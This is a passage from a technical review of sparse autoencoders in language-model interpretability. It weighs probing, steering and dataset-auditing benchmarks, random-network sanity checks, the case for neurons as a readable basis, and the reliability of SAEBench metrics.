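where xₜ is the activation at token t. The weights aₜ add up to one, and each is proportional to exp(q·xₜ). If v is the medicine direction and q is five times that direction, nearly all the weight goes to the medical token when there is one. The score is then close to 1 for the second text and −0.5 for the first.

Kantamneni and colleagues tried both kinds of pooling on a random sample of their datasets. Without pooling, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. With max-pooled latents, they beat last-token baselines on 19.6%. Once the baselines included attention probes, the figure fell to 8.7%. Each percentage represents wins on a dozen datasets or fewer, but a team that stopped after the second comparison could have announced a real advantage for SAEs.

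Kantamneni and colleagues did not have the biology data, so they couldn't test whether an attention probe would have removed the advantage there. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that attention might improve both kinds of classifier. They had also trained their SAEs on a mixture with extra biology text, which gave the SAEs help that the raw activations lacked. The mixture behind the 0.96 was 90% biology. That may be why these latents still worked under translation when the "living room" latent did not, and it means that a team with a general-purpose dictionary may not get the same result.

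Pooling probably doesn't explain every disagreement. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss another study, by Gallifant and colleagues, in which SAE classifiers beat baselines that used only the last token. Those baselines were weak, but the two groups also differed in their data, classifiers and ways of choosing latents. Finding out how much each difference contributed would require experiments that change one at a time.

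### Steering on AxBench

A linear probe has an advantage in detecting a concept because it is trained on labeled examples of that concept. Steering is a different test, because a direction that detects a concept may not make a model write about it.

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a dozen methods on both jobs. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in the two-billion-parameter and nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from the labels of latents in public SAEs, so the SAEs had a latent that supposedly matched each one. A language model generated 144 training examples for every concept. The detection test also contained hard negatives, such as texts that used a related word in a different sense.

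For steering, each method had to make the model work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. The methods worked as follows:

- Prompting put a request to include the concept, written by another language model, in front of the instruction.
- LoRA fine-tuned the model on examples that contained the concept.
- The difference in means subtracted the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, then added the result to the model's activations.
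- The linear probe used its detection weights as the steering direction.
- ReFT-r1, a new method from Wu and colleagues, learned a single direction for both detection and steering.
- The SAE used the decoder direction of the matching latent. A second version used the training examples to choose the latent that detected the concept best.

Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read fluently (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

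H = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with scores of 1, 2 and 2 gets 1.5, and an answer with a zero for any of the three scores gets zero. For methods that add a vector, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the one that worked best on five instructions and tested it on five others. The table averages over the models and layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) | How often it beat the SAE at steering |
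|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE, matching latent | 0.695 | 0.165 | – |
| SAE, latent chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested | not tested |

An answer that is acceptable on all three counts scores at least 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at most about one in six SAE-steered answers was acceptable. The scores also imply that at least 45% of the prompted answers were acceptable. Asking the model to mention something worked far better than adjusting its activations, and the gap was wider in the larger model.

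Among the methods that adjust activations, the SAE steered slightly worse than the difference in means and better than the linear probe. A method's rank in detection is therefore a poor guide to its rank in steering. Likewise, choosing latents with labelled examples raised the SAE's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made its steering slightly worse. Even the higher detection score was only just above that of a classifier that counted words.

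The benchmark took its concepts from the SAEs' own labels, which should have helped the SAEs, but many of the labels were poor. They were generated automatically and tended to describe particular words rather than broader ideas. If a latent's label is wrong, the benchmark scores the latent on a concept other than the one it produces. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that bad labels accounted for at least part of the SAEs' poor performance.

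Other steering comparisons were mixed. Smith and colleagues cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs did well at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a compact code for text patterns. Smith and colleagues thought this was a fairly niche case, with a concept simple enough for an SAE to capture easily. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that, on a benchmark of steering a model into a chosen language, the difference in means scored 84.5 when applied to ordinary activations and 42.3 when applied to SAE latents. The two versions used different layers, so the SAE may not be responsible for the whole gap.

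### Does choosing better latents rescue the tool?

Defenders of SAEs replied that AxBench had steered with the wrong latents. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes latents that respond to a pattern in the input from latents that have an understandable effect on the output. Few latents do both well. A latent that is active whenever a text mentions baseball may do little to make the model write about baseball. Discarding latents with weak effects on the output improved SAE steering by a factor of two to three and made it competitive with supervised methods.

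Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, built on this in a direct reply to AxBench. They distrusted the automatic labels, so they made new ones from posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their posts by topic. For each pair of latent and tag, they measured how well the share of a post on which the latent was active predicted the tag. They ignored rare tags, discarded latents with weak effects on the output, and kept the 50 best pairs. Then they steered Gemma 2 9B with those latents and scored the answers the way AxBench did.

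The full title of Jørgensen and Hansen's paper states that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines", but the results are more modest. On several forums, the SAEs scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA figure, but they remained behind prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their procedure on one layer and also tested it on a held-out layer, which makes it less likely that they just found lucky settings.

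They also steered with 100 randomly chosen latents under the old labels, and the scores largely matched AxBench's. So the two studies found similar results for the average labelled latent, but they differ on whether the average is the right thing to measure.

AxBench started with a concept and tested whether each method could produce it, while Jørgensen and Hansen started with the dictionary and kept the latents that most clearly matched a tag. Each dictionary had about 131,000 latents, so the 50 best matches can include excellent steering directions even if most latents are useless for steering. This would help a researcher who can choose among those topics, but one who needs to steer toward a particular concept, such as honesty, may not find it on the list.

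The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because Jørgensen and Hansen copied the LoRA score from AxBench and did not train LoRA on the new topics. Those topics may have been easier, since prompting also did better on them. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting improved because the model understood the simpler labels better, and LoRA might have improved for the same reason.

The SAEs had more tuning as well. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths for each latent and chose among them using 15 answers at a time, compared with 14 strengths and five answers in AxBench. (They write that AxBench used one strength for every latent, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing one for each concept.)

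Finally, the new procedure needs labels, so it loses the SAE's advantage of working without them. Once a researcher has posts tagged "baseball", they can also steer with the difference in means, with almost no extra effort. Jørgensen and Hansen did not test that method. A fair comparison would give the difference in means, LoRA and the SAE the same tagged posts, topics and amount of tuning. Until someone runs it, the claim that SAEs beat simple baselines at steering is unproven.

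The rebuttal corrects the impression that SAE directions hardly steer. The selected latents came close to prompting on the part of the score that measures only whether the concept appears, so most of the remaining gap must lie in fluency and following instructions. They also steered better than random latents when both kept their old labels, so the gain did not come only from easier topics. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with latents a form of "controlled damage" and see more use for it in research than in products. They also think the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions. That complaint is reasonable if the aim is to study directions inside a model, but it doesn't matter to a user who only wants the model to discuss baseball.

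### Finding faults in datasets

SAEs were more useful for finding flaws in a dataset, which none of these comparisons had set out to measure. While preparing the harmful-request data, Smith and colleagues looked at the latents that best separated harmful from harmless examples. One of the best seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless examples included questions, but the harmful ones were all instructions, so a classifier could score well by checking for a question mark. The team removed this and other formatting differences before training its probes. They weren't sure they would have found the problem with linear probes alone, unless they had also read the data by hand.

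The clean-up probably helped the winning linear probe, because the probe could no longer learn the same shortcuts. Without it, the probe might have scored lower than 0.999 on unfamiliar examples. The comparison therefore leaves out some of the SAE's contribution.

Bricken and colleagues found a similar fault in their biology data. A latent that responded to requests for academic formatting predicted that a prompt was harmless, because such requests were more common among the harmless examples. The team added such wording to 300 harmful prompts, and both classifiers then labeled almost all of them harmless, including the classifier that used no latents. When the team used individual neurons instead of latents to look for weaknesses, the wording they found was far less effective. But single neurons are a weak baseline for this, because they usually respond to several unrelated things.

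Kantamneni and colleagues tried a stronger baseline. They had used an SAE to find a fault in a dataset of human and AI-generated text, where the AI text more often ended in a full stop. They ran an ordinary linear probe, trained on the same data, over 2.8 million tokens of general text and looked at which tokens scored highest. These were mostly punctuation, so the probe revealed the fault too.

The same happened with CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences that people have labeled as grammatical or not. The activations of a latent that responded to ungrammatical text conflicted with many of the labels, and often the label was wrong. Logistic regression also exposed wrong labels. The combined vote of three language models differed from the official label on 25% of 1,000 sentences. The true error rate may be lower, because native speakers in the original study disagreed with only 13% of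 the labels.

The SAE did have one advantage in the CoLA experiment. On the sentences whose labels the vote judged wrong, the single latent was more accurate than a probe with 128 latents, which was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. This is probably because a classifier trained on faulty labels learns to repeat the errors, while an SAE learns its latents from unlabeled text. Across all the sentences, however, the methods were about equally accurate.

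A probe also gives only one direction, which may blend several patterns that an SAE can separate. If the most important pattern is legitimate and the second is an accident of the data, a researcher who looks only at the probe's highest-scoring tokens could miss the second one. SAEs are also convenient for some models, because public websites already offer labelled latents that let a researcher check a dataset quickly without designing a new analysis.

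In the discussion of Google DeepMind's results, Sam Marks, who had worked on using SAEs to remove unwanted patterns from classifiers, argued that SAEs were less impressive for finding faults and could help most when a fault is known but nobody has the data to correct it. His example was a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies and relies partly on gender. A researcher can use the latents' labels to find the ones related to gender and switch them off, without collecting examples that separate gender from profession. A simple method that deletes certain words also did well on this task, which Marks took as a sign that the task was easier than he had thought. Another participant doubted that the data would often be missing, since a team willing to put so much work into interpretability could usually put some of it into collecting better data.

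Using SAEs to check data at least doesn't have to take much compute. The faults are in the data, so the SAE doesn't have to come from the model a team wants to monitor. Smith and colleagues suggest running a dataset through a smaller open model that already has public SAEs, then using the cleaned data to train a probe on the larger model.

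## Did sparse autoencoders beat random controls and plain neurons?

Losing to a linear probe shows that SAEs were not the best tool for a task, but their latents may still describe something the model has learned. Much of the evidence for this is that the latents seem to have a clear meaning. However, people are good at finding meaning in noise. Anyone who reads fifteen passages that activate a latent will probably think of something the passages have in common, and so will a language model asked to name the latent.

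To guard against this, researchers use a random control. They repeat the whole analysis on something with no learned structure, such as an untrained network, and check whether the results look just as convincing.

### The dead salmon

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis at the time found parts of the salmon's brain that predicted which scenes were emotional. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) explains that the analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons. A scanner divides the brain into many small blocks, and the software tests each one. Without a stricter threshold like the one used in genetics, some blocks will pass the test by chance even in a brain with no activity.

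Méloux and colleagues think interpretability has a similar problem. They replaced all the weights in BERT, a language model, with random numbers, then gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the patterns they measured in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, although they did not expect these correlations to survive a statistical correction. But a simple probe trained on the random network's activations predicted the sentiment of new sentences better than chance.

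The probe probably works because even a random network produces different activations for "dreadful" and "delightful", and the probe can learn which is which. Its success shows that the activations contain this information, but it doesn't show that the network learned to judge sentiment. A fairer analysis would run the same probe on the trained network and credit training only with its improvement over the random network.

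Méloux and colleagues call passing such a control "a low bar". In very small networks, researchers have searched through every possible explanation of a behaviour and found many that fit equally well but contradict one another. Comparing these explanations with a random control can't show which of them is right.

### An earlier test on saliency maps

Interpretability researchers had used random controls before. A saliency map shades the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) reasoned that the weights hold everything a network has learned, so a map that helps to debug the network must change when the weights change. For the simple function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, one kind of map is just the pair (w₁, w₂), so it passes this test automatically. In real networks, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps before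 and after replacing trained weights with random ones, either in one layer at a time or in successive layers until all the weights were random. In another test, they compared the maps with those of a network trained on shuffled labels.

The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that two established methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced saliency maps that did not depend on the model's weights or training data. The maps had done well on other measures.

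But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images. The researchers made pictures that each contained a shape and a digit, then trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the test on these pictures. Its maps highlighted the object each network had to name and differed from a random network's maps. When a picture contains only one object, a good map and a meaningless outline may both highlight it. A method can therefore fail a random control because the test images cannot reveal a difference.

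### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on open language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of them, including one whose random weights had the same average and spread as the trained ones. They also ran the trained model with fresh noise in place of every token, so that a repeated word gave the model a different input each time.

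To score a latent, a language model read passages on which the latent was active and wrote a description of it. The language model then saw passages with some tokens highlighted and used the description to judge whether the latent was active on those tokens. The test covered 100 latents from each SAE. In the largest model, latents from the trained and randomised versions scored about the same, while latents from the noise version scored near chance. In the smallest models, latents from the randomised versions scored lower than those from the trained versions, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores differed between a trained one-layer model and a random one.

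How could a random network have readable latents? One explanation is that text already has the structure an SAE looks for, with many concepts that each appear rarely, and a random network preserves it. Suppose an activation x is a weighted sum of two concept directions, and a layer multiplies it by a random matrix R:

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂

Rx = a₁(Rf₁) + a₂(Rf₂)

The directions have changed but the strengths a₁ and a₂ have not, so an SAE can still separate the concepts. Real layers also contain non-linear steps. Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that these steps might make the activations sparser, but they did not determine which effect matters more.

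They did find a difference that the scores had missed. For each latent, they measured how widely its activity was spread over different tokens:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … )

Here pₜ is the share of the latent's total activity that falls on token t. With logarithms to base 2, a latent that is active only on the word "river" has H = 0, and one that is equally active on eight words has H = 3. In the trained models, H rose from the early layers to the later ones, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract ideas. H stayed low in the random models because their latents mostly responded to one or a few words, which also makes those latents very easy to describe.

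The check is therefore stronger evidence against the score than against the SAE. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs trained on real models may still find meaningful features. But a high average description score, without a random network for comparison, doesn't show that an SAE's latents capture anything the model learned. The result may not apply to other kinds of data. In an earlier study of models trained on chess games, SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones.

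### SAEs with random parts

Another option is to keep the trained model and randomise the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, after first testing SAEs on artificial data where they knew the right answer. They invented 3,200 concepts, gave each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and built activations in which about 20 concepts were present at a time. Some concepts were common and others rare. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active latents, which nobody knows for a real model.

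All four SAE designs reconstructed the activations fairly well, capturing 71% of the variation. Yet three recovered only 7 to 9% of the concepts, almost all common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every concept was equally common, TopK recovered nearly all of them and the other three almost none. Reconstruction is thus a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the right concepts, and a team looking for rare misbehaviour would care most about the concepts these SAEs missed. The concepts in this test were artificial, however, and unlike real ones, they occurred independently of one another.

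For the main test, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, with parts of the SAE frozen. One version had random decoder directions that never changed. In another, the encoder was random, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each latent. In a third, the decoder directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

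The table shows averages over three runs for one SAE design at one layer of Gemma 2 2B. The detection test used the single latent that best separated examples of a concept from other examples. Guessing scores 0.5 on this test. The editing test replaced some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer for which language Parisians speak as French.

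| Version of the SAE | Variation captured | Detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

An SAE with directions fixed at random kept 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing at detection. This is again the best-of-many effect, because a researcher who uses labels to pick the best of the dictionary's 73,728 latents will find one that works even if the directions are random. Descriptions were also nearly as accurate for an SAE whose directions stayed near their random starting points (0.88) as for the fully trained SAE (0.90).

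Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they write that their controls match trained SAEs. The summary figures compare the trained SAE with whichever control did best on each test, and no single control matched it on every test. The trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on detection and 20 of 30 on editing, and it captured more variation in all 30.

The control that did best at editing wasn't very random either. The paper calculates that the control's directions had practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with any given concept, but a latent can be useful at a lower similarity. Each direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting position, which allowed it to tilt up to 37 degrees. A direction that starts perpendicular to a concept and tilts that far toward it ends with a similarity of 0.6 to the concept, whereas two random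 directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the control had plenty of room to learn. When the team allowed a tilt of only 18 degrees, detection fell slightly, from 0.66 to 0.64, and editing fell from 0.73 to 0.68, so the room for learning explains only part of the result.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs. That seems right. Trained SAEs usually beat the random controls, so training adds something, but much less than the raw scores suggest. A two-point gain from a new SAE design on one of these tests is smaller than the gap between a trained dictionary and a partly random one.

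### Were neurons unreadable after all?

SAEs also had to beat the individual neurons they replaced. Researchers had abandoned neurons because so many seemed to have several unrelated meanings. In October 2026 Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued, as a working hypothesis, that those researchers had judged neurons with weak tools.

In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI counted about 1.7% of a language model's neurons as interpretable on its most generous measure. From recent audits of an open model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand 2 to 4% of them.

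The two percentages come from different models, tools and definitions, so they are not a before-and-after measurement. Counting poles also raises Cammarata's figure, because a neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative becomes two poles with one function each. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on how far one looks into a neuron's weak activations and on what counts as one thing, and that the samples he studied most closely were small. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which a strict judge might count as three functions.

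He thinks most apparent mixtures arise because a neuron comes to respond to related cases during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He also thinks the well-known image neuron that responded to both cats and cars was detecting a V shape they share. Such explanations are hard to assess because an imaginative person can find a link between almost any two things, which is the same problem random controls are meant to catch.

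Cammarata's experiments on image networks are better evidence. If superposition caused neurons to respond to unrelated concepts, a smaller network should pack more of those concepts into each neuron. He trained versions of one image network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as all cars, but did not mix unrelated ones. Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer were readable, but 99 to 100% were readable after he made standard improvements to the architecture and kept the size and training data the same. In the circuit that first suggested superposition, a car detector seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata says that no later part of the network recovers the car signal from those neurons, and that he knows of no second published example. However, he judged readability himself, and an image network may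 not be a good guide to language models.

Cammarata and his colleagues also have a commercial interest, since Goodfire sells interpretability products. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. The commercial interest makes tests by outsiders more valuable, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

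### Tests of plain neurons

On November 10, 2026, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata. The paper tested neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its blocks of neurons, called experts, for each token. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of the neurons' effect on the model's performance therefore comes from strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe.

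AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy because random text rarely mentions the neuron's general topic. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, a description that just said "American places" would be enough to pick out the right passages. Latents from random networks had also passed a similar test.

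In another, more demanding test, the team silenced a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with values that a model predicted from the neuron's description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The test resembles the check that Gao proposed for explanations, but the damage came from silencing one neuron, and errors could add up if researchers simulated a whole network this way.

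Two weeks later, Shone and Dunlap (2026) published a study from outside Goodfire, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which they wrote in Anthropic's fellowship programme. It examined what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on text about a password-cracking tool and on text about the fourth Gospel. The connection is clear from the neuron's output, which adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author.

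When a neuron fires, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the model's running total. If that vector mixed two unrelated concepts, the neuron would add both every time. Shone and Dunlap found such mixing in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts were more spread out, and making a model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of those represented related concepts.

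*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes an attempt to use neurons for practical safety work. An AI agent or a simple search chose suitable neurons, without training on labelled examples.

| Job | How neurons did |
|---|---|
| Detecting harmful text | Generally better than keyword or similarity search, usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples |
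| Steering a model | About as well as trained methods |
| Finding hidden behaviours in altered models | They helped an auditor |

The altered models included model organisms, which researchers train to have a known flaw. For detection, neurons, much like SAEs, are convenient when there are no labels, but a trained classifier usually works better when labels are available.

### What the critics dispute

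Chris Potts of Stanford University, who worked on AxBench, called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. His figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because naming what a neuron responds to is much easier than explaining how billions of parameters together produce an answer.

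In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a critic who writes as inneratom-ai (2026) tested whether the sparsity result held more widely by measuring how many neurons 23 open models needed per token when allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, both far higher than the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues had found in their one model. But the number needed per token rose about twentyfold, because the larger models have so many more neurons. Explaining one prediction of a larger model therefore means reading more neurons, even if each is clear on its own.

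testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, wanted to know which texts Goodfire had used. Interpretability is supposed to help with behaviour that nobody expected, so descriptions should also hold up on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model meets for the first time in a prompt. The post also proposes a simple baseline, which is whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour any better than just reading the prompt.

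The dispute over superposition may partly be about where in the network it occurs. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She sees more need to save space in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. If both used superposition, she argues, interference would create too much noise, and the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. She adds that a method for splitting a network's weights into separate parts found fewer active parts than there were neurons.

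If she is right, SAEs would still have a use even if neurons are readable. Bricken and colleagues trained their early dictionaries on neuron activations, but Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream, which may still need to be broken down into readable features.

### Neurons and SAEs compared directly

A comparison of neurons and SAEs at fully equal effort is hard to find. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest, and it appeared in January 2026, months before Cammarata's essay. It compared the two at circuit tracing, which means finding a small set of components that accounts for a particular behaviour. The team, two of whom had led the work on AxBench, found that circuits made of neurons could be as small and as accurate as those made of SAE latents. About 100 neurons were enough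 to control whether a model matched a verb to its subject.

Neurons had looked worse partly because researchers had not tuned how they measured them. The result depends on using each neuron's own activation rather than the layer's output, which mixes the contributions of many neurons. A better way of estimating each neuron's effect also helped close the gap, according to *Literature Review*, a summary of the paper.

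This covers one kind of task, and the newer evidence for neurons has the opposite imbalance. Goodfire described its neurons with AI agents that could run experiments, while the SAEs in AxBench had automatic labels that were often poor. Better descriptions might help SAE latents just as much. A fair test would give the same agents the same texts and time to describe neurons, latents and random directions, then use all three for the same jobs. Neurons would have the advantage of needing no extra training, because they come with the model. Each SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained took about 12 hours on a high-end processor and covered a single layer of a small model.

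## Which measurements show that an interpretability tool is useful?

Comparing neurons, latents and random directions fairly requires a measure of success. Most claims of progress on SAEs rest on proxy metrics, which a computer can calculate in an hour or two. This lets a team test hundreds of SAEs, but a high score may have little to do with practical value, and some of the scores are unreliable.

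### Proxy metrics and SAEBench

Reconstruction error comes in several versions. A common one measures how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction x̂ replaces the activation x:

loss recovered = (H₀ − Ĥ) / (H₀ − H)

Here H is the model's normal prediction loss, Ĥ is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace it. If these are 2.0, 2.4 and 10.0, the SAE recovers 7.6/8.0, or 95%. The reconstruction has kept most of what the model needs, but the latents may still mean nothing. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example. An SAE with an unlimited dictionary could give every activation its own latent and reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent at a time, but nobody would learn anything from it.

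The other long-standing proxy is the automated explanation score. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks can score well on it. The score also often fails to distinguish between SAE designs.

SAEBench adds six tests to these two:

- Sparse probing picks the one to five latents that best separate examples of a concept from other examples, and trains a classifier on those alone.
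- The absorption test looks for latents with arbitrary gaps, such as a latent for words beginning with S that misses 5% of them.
- RAVEL is the Paris and Tokyo editing test that Korznikov and colleagues used.
- The unlearning test suppresses latents linked to biology and measures whether the model loses that knowledge but keeps the rest.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) is based on Sam Marks's example of a profession classifier that relies partly on gender. The test deletes the latents most closely linked to gender and measures how much this corrects the classifier.
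- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the latents that matter most for recognising one profession and measures whether classifiers for other professions stay accurate.

Absorption arises because the training objective can reward the wrong dictionary. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with a latent for each concept would activate both on a sentence about a pig. If the two directions are perpendicular and each concept has strength 1, the sparsity penalty is 2λ. A single latent pointing along the sum of the two directions can reconstruct the same activation with strength √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a pig latent that includes the mammal direction and a mammal latent that does not activate on pigs. Reconstruction is equally good and the sparsity penalty is lower, but anyone who uses the mammal latent to find mammals will miss the pigs.

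Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and found that better scores on the two older proxies did not reliably lead to better results on other measures. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow concepts together, reconstructed activations less well than its main rivals but did best on five of the eight metrics at the usual levels of sparsity. Enlarging the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved reconstruction and explanation scores but worsened absorption and, for most designs, SCR.

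SAEBench is a way to choose between SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of its tasks, so even the top-ranked SAE could be the wrong tool.

### An audit of the benchmark

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) audits six of the evaluations in SAEBench, which Chanin helped build. One is a newer version of sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues' study instead of the five in the earlier version.

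He first ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed, so any difference between the scores was noise. For SCR with ten latents deleted, the mean score was 0.174 and the standard deviation was 0.008. When a researcher scores two SAEs once each, both scores contain this noise, so their difference has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.008, or about 0.011. To be reliable at the 95% level, the difference has to exceed 2.78 times that:

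2.78 × √2 × 0.008 ≈ 0.031

The multiplier would be the usual 1.96 if the noise were known exactly, but five runs give only a rough estimate of it. A new SAE that scored 0.200 would appear to improve on 0.174 by 15%, but a gap of 0.026 could be due to chance. Averaging three runs of each SAE would lower the threshold to about 0.018.

The minimum reliable difference varies widely between metrics. For the 113-dataset version of sparse probing with five latents, it is 0.008 on a score of 0.800. For TPP with 50 latents deleted, it is 0.083 on a score of 0.094, so a single TPP run is almost uninformative.

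Chanin also checked whether scores rise as an SAE trains. He trained four SAEs with different designs and tested each at 28 points during training. With 500 latents deleted, SCR and TPP scores fell as training progressed, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. With the standard ten latents deleted, SCR still fell for two of the four SAEs.

He then compared four variants of the Matryoshka design that differed in one setting, which is closer to what researchers usually do. He trained each variant three times from different random starting points. Of 34 metrics (counting versions that use different numbers of latents), only seven separated the variants by clearly more than chance. On several of the others, including SCR with ten latents deleted, a different variant won in each of the three sets of training runs. A team that trained and tested each variant once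 would have picked its winner largely by luck.

Four of the seven metrics that passed measure reconstruction. Reconstruction error separates SAEs more cleanly than any other metric in the audit, but nobody knows how useful a small improvement in it is, as Google DeepMind's team had found in its work on SAEs.

Chanin tested whether the other scores measure quality by training 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known concepts. Each SAE had room for about a quarter of the concepts. He then compared the SAEs' benchmark scores with how closely their dictionaries matched the concepts' true directions. The table gives the rank correlation between the two, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

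| Metric | Latents used or deleted | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 1, 4, 16 | 0.55, 0.65, 0.82 |
| TPP | 10, 100, 500 | −0.03, 0.46, 0.60 |
| SCR | 10, 100, 500 | 0.65, −0.15, −0.64 |

TPP's figures were higher, but its correlation was higher still on concepts too rare for the SAEs to be expected to represent, which makes those figures less reassuring. SCR did reasonably well with ten latents deleted, but an artificial SAE that represented the concepts perfectly scored lower on it than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics. The Matryoshka design had done well on both, so these problems weaken part of the case for it, although it also did well on sparse probing, RAVEL and absorption.

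Dropping SCR and TPP makes it harder to detect faults in an SAE's decoder. In another check, Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a real SAE, so that each latent still responded to the right text but was paired with the wrong direction. Both versions of sparse probing and the explanation score hardly changed, because they use only the encoder. Scores on SCR, TPP and RAVEL collapsed. A team that relied on sparse probing alone, the most reliable of the practical metrics, could choose an SAE that was useless for steering.

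The choice of benchmark can change how useful a new SAE design looks. *Shaped SAEs* (Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, October 2026) presents a method that reshapes the activations before an SAE decomposes them. The resulting SAEs beat the available rivals on 36 probing tasks from SAEBench at every setting in the main comparison, but their gains on the 113 datasets were marginal. With a larger dictionary, an existing Matryoshka SAE did as well at one layer and better at another.

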